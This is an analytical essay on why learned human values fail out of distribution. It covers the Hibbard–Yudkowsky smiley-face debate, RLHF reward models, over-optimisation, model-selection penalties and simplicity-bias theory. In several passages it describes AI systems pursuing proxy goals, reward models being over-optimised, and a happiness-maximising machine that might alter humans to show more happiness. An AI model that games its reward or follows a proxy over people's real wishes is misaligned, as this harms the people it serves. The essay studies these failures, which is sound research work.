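# When simplicity bias makes learned human values fail out of distribution

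## How a machine learns what people value, and what it means for it to fail

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people want from examples. Earlier designs relied on rules that programmers wrote. Any finite set of examples fits many accounts of what those people wanted, so the machine has to favour some over others, and many learning methods favour simple ones. A simple account often predicts well on cases like the examples but gives confident, wrong answers on cases unlike them.

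### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's smiley-faces

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed an early version of the idea in his column *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). He argued against governing powerful machines by laws like Isaac Asimov's, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine could look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had been doing and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard also warned that a machine built to maximise average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people.

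Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a 2006 draft book chapter. He asked whether a network that had learned to separate smiling faces from frowning ones would put a tiny picture of a smiley-face in the same class as a smiling human. If so, would a superintelligence with such values end up tiling the galaxy with molecular smiley-faces? *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) quotes the passage.

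Hibbard found this absurd. In an email with the subject line *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human being, and that it "will certainly not be fooled". In his public reply, he complained more sharply that Yudkowsky had imagined a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but not to tell a smiley from a face. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) repeats this complaint, citing later critics who say that counting smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence.

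Yudkowsky's answer distinguishes telling two things apart from classifying them. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in his second email of the exchange that a superintelligence can of course tell a smiley from a face, since the two images have different pixels and a test for equality would do. But it may still put them in the same class, because nothing in an image marks it as a good example. Yudkowsky (2008) illustrated this in *Magical Categories* with a toy dataset. The positive examples are three smiles, and the negative ones are frowns, cats, a boat and a car. Later the machine meets a new smile, some galaxies and two molecular smiley-faces. One classification accepts the new smile and rejects the molecular faces, another accepts all three, and both agree with every label in the training data, as do vastly more classifications. A black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there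 are $2^{65536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles, and no training set comes close to singling one out.

Yudkowsky (2006) had also raised a problem of timing in his first email. While the machine is weak, it cannot produce molecular smileys, so nobody can label one "not a smile". By the time it can, its makers' frowns are outweighed by the number of smileys. Hibbard had by then moved on to a design in which the machine keeps relearning what happiness looks like, guided by people's agreement. Yudkowsky thought this shifted the problem to what counts as agreement. Relearning does help by adding labels for new cases, but only if people can supply them before the machine acts.

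Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a well-known story in which an army network learned to spot cloudy days instead of camouflaged tanks, because all the photographs with tanks in them were taken on cloudy days. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected the many versions and concluded that the episode probably never happened. The story likely grew out of a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. The logical point doesn't depend on the story, but it is fairly modest. It shows that the labels leave the smiley-face question open, but not which answer any real learner would reach or whether more capable learners would reach the same answer as people.

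In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) later conceded a different problem with the 2001 proposal, which is that it might lead a machine to alter humans so that they express more happiness. A recogniser that identified every smile correctly would still have this problem, because smiling is different from being happy.

### From comparisons to scores

Hibbard's two stages, a recogniser first and then a machine that the recogniser rewards, closely resemble the way developers now train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers train a language model to answer users' questions, fit a reward model to human preferences they have collected, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model. Developers also train on problems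 where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, but Lambert treats that as a separate method. Developers use human preferences where no such check exists, for style and for wishes that are hard to put into numbers.

Developers train a reward model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking which one a person preferred. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response.

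No annotator ever supplied that number, so something has to connect scores to choices. The usual connection is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to decline a wedding invitation. The reward model gives response A, which is short and warm, a score of 3, and response B, which is stiff, a score of 1. The scores differ by 2, so the model predicts that a person would choose A with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 88%. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 50%. Scores of 103 and 101 would also give about 88%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores.

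Training works backward from the annotators' choices to the rewards. For each pair, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the annotator chose A and 2.13 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the network to make the total penalty over all pairs as small as it can. This procedure is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it.

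The formula assumes that one number captures everything that matters to the annotator, that preferences are never circular, and that it makes no difference who the annotator is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that real data often violate these assumptions. The 0.88 is a prediction about a person's choice, and a single response's score can't be read as the probability that the response is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step for anyone who needs that probability.

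### What happens when another model trains on the scores

In the last step of RLHF, the reward model replaces the annotators. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. But the annotators compared responses that the language model wrote before this step began. Each successful update therefore moves its responses away from the ones people judged and towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake.

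Developers restrain the drift with a penalty. The quantity that the language model learns to maximise is

$$R(s,a) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the score of response $a$ to prompt $s$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty slows the movement. It cannot abolish it without abolishing the training too.

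Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual result, called over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses, as people judge it, stagnates or falls. They also show that more labels of the original kind won't necessarily fix it. Even if a reward model is the best fit to unlimited comparisons of the starting model's responses, a different one will generally fit better on the responses of the later, changed model. Their argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, so its best approximation depends on which responses it is fitted to. The argument doesn't assume a preference for simplicity, so not every case of over-optimisation should be treated as evidence of one.

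An experiment by Gao and colleagues showed the separation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces its results. Ackermann and colleagues explain that the experiment used a large reward model in place of human annotators, and a smaller reward model learned to imitate it. Gao and colleagues then trained the language model on the smaller model's scores alone, while the large model scored the same outputs for reference. The gap between the two scores measures over-optimisation. This is a useful simulation of the problem rather than a direct test, because the large model stands in for people.

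### Hypotheses, simplicity and unfamiliar cases

The remaining terms are easier to understand with an example that doesn't involve computers. A family goes abroad in spring and asks a neighbour to sort its post. To show her what matters, the parents leave her two hundred letters from the winter, sorted into two piles, "keep" and "bin". Every letter in the "keep" pile happens to have a handwritten address, and every letter in the "bin" pile has a printed one.

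A hypothesis is a rule that gives an answer for every case, including cases the learner never saw in training. "Keep the handwritten letters" and "keep whatever the family would be sorry to lose" are both hypotheses, and both fit all two hundred letters. If the neighbour settles on the handwriting rule because it is simpler, she shows simplicity bias, which is a learner's tendency to prefer simpler hypotheses among those that fit its data.

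Simplicity is usually measured by description length, the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis down in a given code. Suppose the code offers eight features of a letter to choose from, so that naming one takes three bits. A rule that mentions only handwriting then takes three bits, and a rule that mentions handwriting, hospitals and the tax office takes nine, before counting the words that join them. Which rule is simplest depends heavily on the code. In a code with a very short symbol for "whatever the family would be sorry to lose", the rule the parents had in mind would be the short one.

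Post is in distribution when it comes from the same range and mix of cases as the training data, which here is the winter's post. In April the hospital sends a letter about an operation, in an envelope with a printed address. That letter is out of distribution. It is also a distinguishing case, which means that two hypotheses make different predictions about it despite agreeing on most of the training data (here, on all of it). Handwriting was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but is not what the label is about.

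The neighbour throws away the hospital letter without hesitating. This is a confident error, meaning a wrong answer to which the learner gives high probability or a large score margin. Her confidence causes much of the harm, because the same faulty rule would have been harmless if she had hesitated and phoned first.

Reward models can make the same kind of mistake, and the Bradley-Terry formula shows how their confidence can grow. Suppose annotators liked responses that contained a concrete example, and the reward model learned to add 2 points for each one. A response with one extra example then has a 0.88 probability of being preferred to an otherwise equal one, which may be about right for the pairs annotators saw. If the score keeps rising at that rate, a response with four extra, useless examples leads by 8 points and its probability exceeds 0.999, even though no annotator ever judged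 such a pair.

In a machine that acts, the counterpart of a shortcut is a proxy goal. Pursuing a proxy goal earns high reward in training but leads to different actions than the intended goal would in other situations. For example, if the family had paid the neighbour for each handwritten letter she saved, she might have started writing letters herself to earn more money.

### Three failures that look alike

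The hospital letter could have ended up in the bin for other reasons, and from the outside they would look much the same.

She might have had too little data. From six letters, she could have learned almost any rule, such as keeping the blue envelopes. More letters from the same winter would fix that, and testing her on a few letters she had not yet seen would reveal the mistake.

The labels might have been wrong. Perhaps the parents dreaded hospital letters and threw them all away, in which case she learned exactly what they taught her. Preference data can have the same problem. Reasonable annotators disagree, and a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. Hibbard's 2014 concession is another example, since a label that accurately records a smile is still a wrong label for happiness. More labels from the same source would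 entrench the error, so somebody has to go back and ask what the labels should have been.

It is also possible that the labels were right and plentiful, but she extended them with a simple hypothesis that is false in April. This is the failure people mean when they say that simplicity bias makes learned values fail. The ordinary check would miss it: if fifty winter letters were held back to test her, she would get all fifty right. Two thousand more winter letters wouldn't help, because the handwriting rule matches the family's real wishes on every one of them. The missing hospital letter is in a sense a shortage of data too, but of one particular kind of case, and someone has to know or guess which kind to look for.

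These failures occur together in real datasets. Jeremy Tien and colleagues, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), studied tasks in which a learned reward looked "deceptively close to the true reward" on the training distribution but still produced bad behaviour once an agent optimised it. Irrelevant input features made this more likely, and removing them eliminated some of the problems. Noisy labels made generalisation worse. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for a reward model's dependence on such accidental correlations.

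A learner's use of a shortcut doesn't by itself show that simplicity bias caused its failure. The learner must have preferred the simpler hypothesis to another that fits the data equally well, and that hypothesis must be wrong on the new cases. The preference must also have caused the error, so that a learner without it would have done better given the same examples. In the story of the letters, the error could have had another cause. Handwriting is the most visible thing on an envelope, so a neighbour who went by whatever caught her eye would have binned the same letter even if she had no preference for simple rules.

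## Theory of model selection: when the simpler hypothesis predicts well, and why it can be confidently wrong

### What the standard methods penalise

The neighbour who sorted the post had two rules that fitted all two hundred letters, and she took the shorter one. Statisticians make the same kind of choice when they pick a formula for their data, and they call it model selection. A model is a family of hypotheses that share a form but differ in the values of some adjustable numbers, called parameters. For example, "People prefer longer answers, to some degree" is a model with one parameter, the degree. Fitting the model means using the data to choose a value for that parameter, which leaves a single hypothesis.

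Adding parameters to a model never worsens its best fit to the training data and usually improves it, because the extra flexibility lets the model fit noise in the sample. A statistician who chose by fit alone would therefore pick the most complicated model. The usual remedy is to weigh fit against a penalty for complexity. *Model Comparison and the Principle of Parsimony* (Vandekerckhove, Matzke and Wagenmakers, 2014) compares the main ways of doing this.

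The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, dates from 1973. A model's score is

$$\text{AIC} = -2\ln L + 2k$$

where $L$ is the probability that the fitted model gives to its own training data and $k$ is the number of parameters. The lowest score wins. Hirotugu Akaike wanted to know how well a fitted model would predict a second sample of the same size from the same source. The training data give too rosy a picture of this. The parameters have adapted to accidents in the first sample, which improves the apparent fit by $k$ on average, and the same accidents then mislead the model on the second sample, which costs about another $k$.

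The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, uses a penalty of $k \ln n$ instead, where $n$ is the number of data points. Suppose annotators have made 1,000 comparisons. A one-parameter model that uses only length reaches a log-probability of −600, and a three-parameter model that also uses tone and the number of examples reaches −596. The AIC scores are 1,202 and 1,198, so AIC favours the larger model. Under BIC, each parameter adds 6.9 to the score. The BIC scores for the same data are about 1,207 and 1,213, so BIC favours the smaller model.

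Bayesian model comparison penalizes flexible models without an explicit penalty term. It scores each model by how probable the model made the data before any fitting, averaged over all the values its parameters could have taken. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible datasets, leaving less for the one that occurred. For example, if eight features of an envelope are equally plausible beforehand and only handwriting fits the letters, the model "some single feature of the envelope decides" gives the observed piles one eighth of the probability that "handwriting decides" gives them. This factor of eight corresponds to three bits, the same number needed to name one feature out of eight.

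The minimum description length principle turns that coincidence into a method. Suppose the parents have to send their sorting to a relative who has the same two hundred letters, unsorted. They can send a rule and a list of corrections. The best hypothesis is the one with the shortest total length of rule and corrections.

AIC is designed to select models that predict well, as is cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. BIC and Bayesian model selection are designed to find the most probable model, and with enough data they select the smallest candidate that contains the truth, if there is one. According to van Ommen (2015), in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, these two goals inherently conflict. AIC usually reaches good predictions with less data, but it sometimes chooses needlessly complex models no matter how much data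 it has. Researchers still disagree about which penalty is right. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, defend a Bayesian version of message length and argue that AIC is inadequate for many problems on which message length does well. Two statisticians who both prefer the simpler hypothesis can therefore choose different models.

### When a longer hypothesis pays for itself

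Description length is the most useful of these measures for learned values because it applies to rules as well as to formulas whose parameters can be counted. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use it in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* to work out which hypothesis a simplicity-seeking learner will choose as it gets more data.

Let $L(h)$ be the number of bits needed to write down hypothesis $h$. The learner then encodes the training labels with the help of $h$. A label to which $h$ gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a label that $h$ predicted confidently is nearly free and a surprising one is expensive. For $N$ training cases, the expected total is

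$$\text{total bits} = L(h) + N \cdot b(h)$$

where $b(h)$ is the average number of bits per label. Some of $b(h)$ is unavoidable, because annotators are partly unpredictable and no hypothesis can remove that. The rest is the excess that comes from the hypothesis's own mistakes, and only this excess affects the comparison between hypotheses.

On a graph of total bits against $N$, each hypothesis is a straight line. It starts at $L(h)$ and climbs by $b(h)$ with every case. A short, inaccurate hypothesis starts low and climbs steeply, and a long, accurate one starts high and climbs slowly. They cross at

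$$N^* = \frac{L(h_2) - L(h_1)}{b(h_1) - b(h_2)}$$

Suppose a reward model could learn either of two rules from preference pairs. "Prefer the longer answer" takes 20 bits to describe and matches the annotators 90% of the time. If it predicts with 90% confidence, each label it gets right takes 0.15 bits to encode and each one it gets wrong takes 3.32, for an average of 0.469. "Prefer the more accurate answer" takes 520 bits to describe, because the learner has to encode a good deal about what makes an answer accurate. It matches the annotators 98% of the time, and the average label takes 0.141 bits.

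After 1,000 comparisons, the length rule needs 489 bits in total and the accuracy rule needs 661, so a learner that minimises the total prefers the length rule. The accuracy rule takes 500 more bits to describe but saves 0.328 bits on each label, so it makes up the difference after about 1,530 comparisons. After 3,000, the accuracy rule needs 944 bits and the length rule needs 1,427.

In this favourable case, simplicity bias delays the right answer, and more data of the same kind fixes it. This depends entirely on the eight-point difference in accuracy. If the longer answer had also been the more accurate one in every training pair, $b(h_1)$ and $b(h_2)$ would be equal, the lines would be parallel, and the accuracy rule would stay 500 bits behind however many comparisons were added.

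### Guarantees for new cases from the same source

There are good mathematical reasons for preferring short hypotheses. One of the clearest is a bound that Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, use to link compression with generalisation. For a hypothesis of $K$ bits and $n$ training cases, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

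$$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{error on training cases} + \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

It rests on counting the possible rules. There are only about a million 20-bit rules, so it is very unlikely that one of them would fit 10,000 labels well but poorly predict new labels from the same source. There are $2^{520}$ rules of 520 bits, so many that some will fit by luck.

With 10,000 comparisons and $\delta$ at 1%, the upper bound on error in new cases is 13.0% for the length rule and 15.5% for the accuracy rule. With 50,000 comparisons, the bounds are 11.4% and 8.0%. These are worst-case figures, and actual errors are usually much lower. But they show how a short rule can deserve more trust than a long one that fits the data better, and how that advantage fades as the number of comparisons grows.

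"New cases" in this bound means further cases from the same source as the training cases. AIC has the same restriction. Moll, Steel and Montgomery point out in *AIC and the challenge of complexity* that AIC's argument for simplicity requires the same probability distribution to generate both the data used for fitting and the data to be predicted, and that philosophers and scientists often overlook this. The paper is about ecology, where the future being forecast may not resemble the past. A reward model is in a similar position once another model starts writing responses to get high scores from it.

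For problems with inputs and outputs, the standard AIC formula makes an even narrower assumption. Van Ommen shows that it estimates the error on new outputs for the same inputs. For preference pairs, that would mean showing the same prompts and responses to new annotators. Even when new inputs come from the original source, they differ slightly from the old ones, and AIC underestimates the error. The underestimate grows with the size of the model, so AIC tends to favor models that are too complex.

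### Predictions far from the training data

Penalties such as AIC's account for errors in estimating parameters from a limited sample. Extrapolation adds another kind of error that better parameter estimates don't fix, because a formula can describe one range of cases perfectly and have the wrong shape outside it.

Van Ommen's extra-sample AIC (XAIC) corrects part of the problem by replacing AIC's penalty $2k$ with $k + \kappa$. The remaining $k$ still corrects for the fit to the training sample. The term $\kappa$ measures how much the estimation error matters at the inputs where someone wants a prediction, and it grows as those inputs move away from the training data. For a straight line fitted to points with known noise, $\kappa = 1 + z^2$, where $z$ is the distance from the average training input in standard deviations. At one standard deviation, $\kappa$ is 2 and XAIC agrees with AIC,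 but at four, $\kappa$ is 17. A sixth-degree polynomial is much more flexible, and if the training inputs follow a bell curve, its $\kappa$ at four standard deviations is roughly 4,600.

In one test, van Ommen generated 100 noisy points from the function $|x|$, with inputs clustered around zero, and used several methods to select among polynomials of degree zero to six. AIC selected a degree between five and six on average. A version of XAIC that selects separately for each new input picked similarly complex curves at zero, but constants or straight lines at $x = 4$. This worked well compared with its competitors, but the predictions could still be far off. The true value at 4 is 4, and a constant that fits the training points predicts about 0.8. In tests with six input variables, selecting separately for each input did worse than plain AIC in two cases out of four.

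XAIC therefore recommends simpler models further from the data, which is a problem for anyone hoping to cure simplicity bias with a better penalty. The letters example shows why XAIC can't help. Suppose handwriting and importance are coded as two features that coincide on every winter letter. A model that uses only handwriting and one that uses only importance then have the same fit and the same number of parameters. If half the winter letters were in each pile, the models also have the same $\kappa$ for the hospital letter, so their scores tie. If a few winter letters had separated the features, a model that used both would have a very large $\kappa$ for the hospital letter. That would be a useful warning that the data provide little information about such a case, but it wouldn't show which feature the family cares about. The derivation of XAIC also assumes that the model contains the truth,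 which a handwriting model doesn't.

*Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2000) proposes a more direct check from psychology, which is to fit each model under one set of conditions and then test it, with its parameters frozen, under different conditions. Ordinary cross-validation instead randomly splits data from a single set of conditions. With a large sample the two halves become almost identical, so the model that fits one half best will nearly always predict the other best too.

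The researchers tried this on simulated choices between risky actions. They fitted three models to 17 conditions with small or medium payoffs and tested them on 12 with large ones. One model had a single free parameter and another had six. The third had only two, but it alone included the psychological principle that a difference in value is harder to detect when the outcomes vary widely.

| Model | AIC relative to the true model, small and medium payoffs | Misfit relative to the true model, large payoffs |
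|---|---|---|
| One parameter, no principle | 840.8 | 6,420 |
| Six parameters, no principle | 44.8 | 74,216 |
| Two parameters, with the principle | 176.8 | 272 |

Lower is better in both columns. The six-parameter model, the most complicated one, had the best AIC but did more than ten times worse on the large payoffs than even the oversimplified model. The model with the principle easily did best there, although its assumption about how people value money was wrong. The test favored that model, since Busemeyer and Wang generated the choices from a theory that contains the same principle. Even so, the result is a clear counterexample to the idea that failure outside the training range must come from too much simplicity. The best model was the one whose form stayed right when the payoffs changed, and counting parameters would not have identified it.

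The method requires someone to find distinguishing cases, which are new conditions where the models make different predictions. It also assumes that the right parameters are the same in both settings, which may not be true of people who care about different things when the stakes are high.

### A lower and an upper threshold for robust learning

Marty and colleagues combine these two kinds of failure in one account. They consider training data from several environments, which differ in how the features relate to the labels. A robust hypothesis uses only features whose link to the label is the same in every environment. It competes with a shorter hypothesis that uses a shortcut and a longer one that identifies which environment a case comes from and applies the pattern that holds there.

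When data are scarce, the learner chooses the shortcut. It switches to the robust hypothesis once there are enough cases for that hypothesis's better accuracy to outweigh its extra length. Marty and colleagues call this number of cases $N_{\min}$. At some larger number, $N_{\max}$, the learner switches again, to a longer, environment-dependent hypothesis that predicts the training labels better still but may fail in a new environment. Both numbers come from the crossing formula above. A larger gap in length delays a switch, and a larger gap in accuracy brings it forward.

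Suppose that, in the annotator example, two contractors supplied the comparisons, and one contractor's staff liked formal answers while the other's liked chatty ones. A rule that recognises each contractor from the formatting of the prompts and adjusts to its taste might take 5,520 bits to describe and be right 99% of the time, which adds 0.081 bits per label. It overtakes the accuracy rule after about 82,400 comparisons. A learner that minimises total bits would follow length up to 1,530 comparisons, accuracy from there to 82,400, and the contractors' tastes after that. If a third contractor then takes over, the rule learned from the largest dataset performs worst of the three.

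Simplicity bias had been preventing the failure seen in that last range, not causing it. Marty and colleagues draw the odd but correct conclusion that limiting the training data can sometimes make a learner more robust. This is hard to use in practice because finding $N_{\max}$ requires knowing which features are robust, and someone who knew that could simply remove the others.

They tested the theory on a version of Colored MNIST, a standard task that uses tinted images of handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as below five or not. In the first experiment, low digits were green and high digits red in three quarters of the images, and the colours were reversed in the rest. Colour alone therefore gave the right answer 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always gave it but is harder to learn.

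For the second experiment, they reversed 15% of the labels at random, so shape could predict the label at most 85% of the time. They made the two colour schemes equally common, so colour alone could not predict the label. They also added a watermark, a strip of 32 black or white pixels at the edge of the image, drawn from 50 patterns for each colour scheme. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could tell which scheme applied and then read the label off the colour.

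To predict when a network would switch from one feature to another, the researchers needed the description length of each hypothesis. They estimated it by training networks on images in which only one feature carried information, starting with a few images and adding more. They used the total excess error, in bits, that built up before the network mastered the feature as the description length. By this measure, a hypothesis is simple if a network learns it from few examples. To find when the switch actually happened, they trained new networks on the full images at many dataset sizes and shuffled one feature at a time to see how far accuracy fell. They placed the switch at the dataset size where shuffling the new feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

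The networks switched from colour to shape in the first experiment and from shape to watermarks in the second, at about the predicted sizes. Noisier colours made the first switch happen earlier, and a larger set of watermarks delayed the second. Across all settings, predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

That is a strong result for a theory with so few ingredients, but its scope is narrow. The description lengths came from the learning curves of the same kind of network the theory was meant to predict. The experiment therefore shows that how quickly a network learns each feature alone, together with how well that feature predicts, determines which one wins when they compete, but not that an independent standard of simplicity governs the network. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because the method requires training from scratch at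 every dataset size. The theory treats the features as separate and predicts an abrupt switch between them, while the real networks changed over gradually and used a mixture in between. The experiment also didn't test human preferences, which rarely come in separable features. Evidence on larger networks comes from the experiments on what neural networks find simple.

### Why the wrong answer comes with confidence

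The thresholds explain which hypothesis a learner chooses, but not why it would be confident in that choice on a case unlike any it has seen. A cautious learner could keep several hypotheses and lower its confidence wherever they disagree. Bayesian learners do this, and their confidence can be derived in a short calculation.

Let $h_1$ be the shorter hypothesis, $h_2$ the longer one and $D$ the training data. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after the data are in:

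$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

The first factor on the right compares how well the hypotheses predicted the data, and the second is the odds before any data arrived. A learner that prefers short descriptions halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit of description length, so $P(h)$ is proportional to $2^{-L(h)}$ and the prior odds are $2^{L(h_2) - L(h_1)}$.

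If the two hypotheses give the same probability to every training label, the first factor is 1, so the odds after training equal the odds before. If one hypothesis is 10 bits shorter, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in its favour, whether the learner has seen ten comparisons or ten million. More data can make the learner more confident that one of the two is right, rather than some third hypothesis, but it can't affect the choice between them.

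Now the learner meets a distinguishing case, such as a short, accurate answer beside a long, wrong one. Each hypothesis predicts its own favourite with 98% confidence. Weighting the two predictions by the odds gives

$$\frac{1024}{1025} \times 0.98 + \frac{1}{1025} \times 0.02 \approx 0.979$$

as the probability that a person would prefer the long, wrong answer. The careful Bayesian learner, which kept both hypotheses, is almost as confident as a learner that kept only the shorter one. As a difference between two scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, 97.9% is a margin of more than 3.8 points. With a gap of a single bit the same calculation gives 66%, which would be a fair signal of doubt. Ten bits is not much, about the cost of naming one item in a list of a thousand, and it is already enough to silence the other hypothesis.

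Correctly labeled cases where the two rules disagree quickly shift the evidence toward the accuracy rule. Suppose the annotator prefers the short, accurate answer. The accuracy rule gave this label a probability of 0.98 and the length rule gave it 0.02, a ratio of 49, so the label adds 5.6 bits of evidence for the accuracy rule. About 90 such labels are enough to overcome a gap of 500 bits. If the accuracy rule is right only 98% of the time, an occasional label will count against it, and the number needed rises to about 93.

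Ordinary data collection may supply hardly any distinguishing cases. If one comparison in a hundred is a distinguishing case, it takes about 9,000 comparisons to get 90 of them. If one in ten thousand is, it takes about 900,000. If the source never produces one, the learner will keep favoring the simpler hypothesis. Someone who knew what to look for could write 90 such cases in an afternoon.

The story of the letters left open whether the preference for short descriptions causes the confident error. This derivation shows that it does, at least for a learner of this kind. Without that preference, both rules would start with equal probability, and the same data would lead to a prediction of 50% on the distinguishing case. Odds of 1,024 to 1 would be exactly right if the shorter rule were correct in 1,024 out of every 1,025 such pairs. They are wrong when the thing to be learned belongs to a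 class that usually takes many bits to describe in the learner's code, and annotators' reasons for preferring an answer may well be such a class.

The derivation describes an idealised learner. Real reward models don't compute Bayesian odds, and a neural network need not weigh hypotheses by their description length. Response length is a realistic choice of shortcut, since reward models do learn it from human comparisons, but experiments are needed to determine whether they learn it because it is simple.

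### Does simplicity depend on the language?

Which rule is shortest depends on the code, as the example of the letters showed. One can object that any hypothesis is short in a suitable code, so preferring short hypotheses favours none in particular.

The traditional answer comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A program in one general-purpose language will run in another if an interpreter comes with it. The shortest programs for the same output in two languages can therefore differ in length by at most the length of an interpreter, which does not depend on the output. As data accumulate, this fixed difference matters less and less.

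This reply is sound for large problems in which the data distinguish the hypotheses, but it fails in the case that matters most here, when two hypotheses agree on all the data. No term then grows to outweigh the constant, so the choice of language can permanently determine which hypothesis is selected. The constants aren't negligible either. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, put those in their theorem at around 100 to 500 and call them relatively small, but 500 bits is as large as the whole gap between the length rule and the accuracy rule.

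Simplicity is therefore best treated as a property of a learner and its data together. Marty and colleagues include the learner in their definition of length. They suggest that earlier training on varied material shortens some hypotheses by storing part of their content in the network. If a language model had already learned most of what makes an answer accurate, the accuracy rule might take only 70 further bits instead of 520. It would then overtake the length rule after about 150 comparisons, and nine cases that distinguish the two rules would be enough to overcome the gap. The theory still makes predictions, but only after someone has measured which hypotheses are short for the learner in question.

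Counting parameters doesn't avoid the problem. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober, who brought AIC to the attention of philosophers in 1994, noticed an apparent way to defeat it. Someone can fit a complicated curve to the data, then present that one curve as a model in its own right. The curve has no adjustable parameters left, so it gets no penalty under AIC and scores better than the model it came from. *Simplicity and the Sub Family Problem for Model Selection* attributes this to the choice of candidates, because trading fit against simplicity leads to good inferences only among models that one had some reason to consider apart from the current data. A code likewise has to be fixed before anyone sees the labels, because someone who designs it afterwards can give their favourite hypothesis a very short name.

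### No learner wins on every problem

The other objection comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, the best known of which David Wolpert proved in 1996. They imply that, averaged over all possible problems, preferring simple hypotheses works no better than preferring complicated ones or having no preference.

Lattimore and Hutter prove in a few lines that if every possible labelling of a finite set of cases is equally likely, all learners do equally badly on average on the cases they haven't seen. When the only labels are "keep" and "bin", exactly half of the labellings that agree with what a learner has seen give any particular unseen case the label "keep", and half give it "bin". The learner therefore can't infer anything about the unseen cases from the labels it has seen, and it is wrong about them half the time on average. The same argument shows that all learners do equally badly when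 there are more than two possible labels.

The weak point is the assumption that all labellings are equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter remark that under this assumption, even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one. Almost all labellings are patternless. A random string of bits has less than a one in 500,000 chance of being compressible by at least 20 bits. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including image collections and tables on various subjects. Most of the labels compressed far below their original size, which would be almost impossible if they had been drawn at random. Real problems have structure, so a learner that favours structure has an advantage on them.

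I find no good reason to doubt that reply as a defence of simplicity in general.

Goldblum and colleagues distinguish problems on which a learner generalises poorly from test cases outside the training distribution, and their argument does not address the latter. Even if human preferences are highly compressible, a learner could still compress its sample of them in the wrong way.

Lattimore and Hutter give a small example of this. The inputs are the sixteen strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label of each string is its first digit, which is a very simple rule. The learner sees the labels of only the first eight strings. These strings all begin with 0, so their labels are all 0, and the simplest hypothesis that fits is probably "the label is always 0". That hypothesis is wrong on all eight remaining strings.

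Then they let coin tosses decide which strings the learner sees. The labelled strings now very likely include some that begin with 1, which rule out "always 0", so the simplest hypothesis that still fits is very likely the correct one. Lattimore and Hutter admit that with only sixteen strings the choice of language could change the result, but they expect this effect to disappear with more than a thousand. They also prove a general version for randomly chosen training data: the share of errors is at most roughly twice the rule's description length divided by the number of labelled cases. For a 520-bit rule and 100,000 labels, that is about 1%, ignoring constants. The theorem holds only if the training data are chosen at random from all the cases the learner will have to label, including the half that begins with 1.

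## Theory of value inference: why simplicity does not single out what a person wants

Once Lattimore and Hutter's learner is given random strings from both halves, it very likely finds the right rule, because the labels it is given are the same kind of thing it has to predict. Inferring values from behaviour is harder, because a machine observes what people do but has to work out what they want, and when people make mistakes, their actions don't match what they want. Even a record of what a person would do in every possible situation is not enough to determine what they want.

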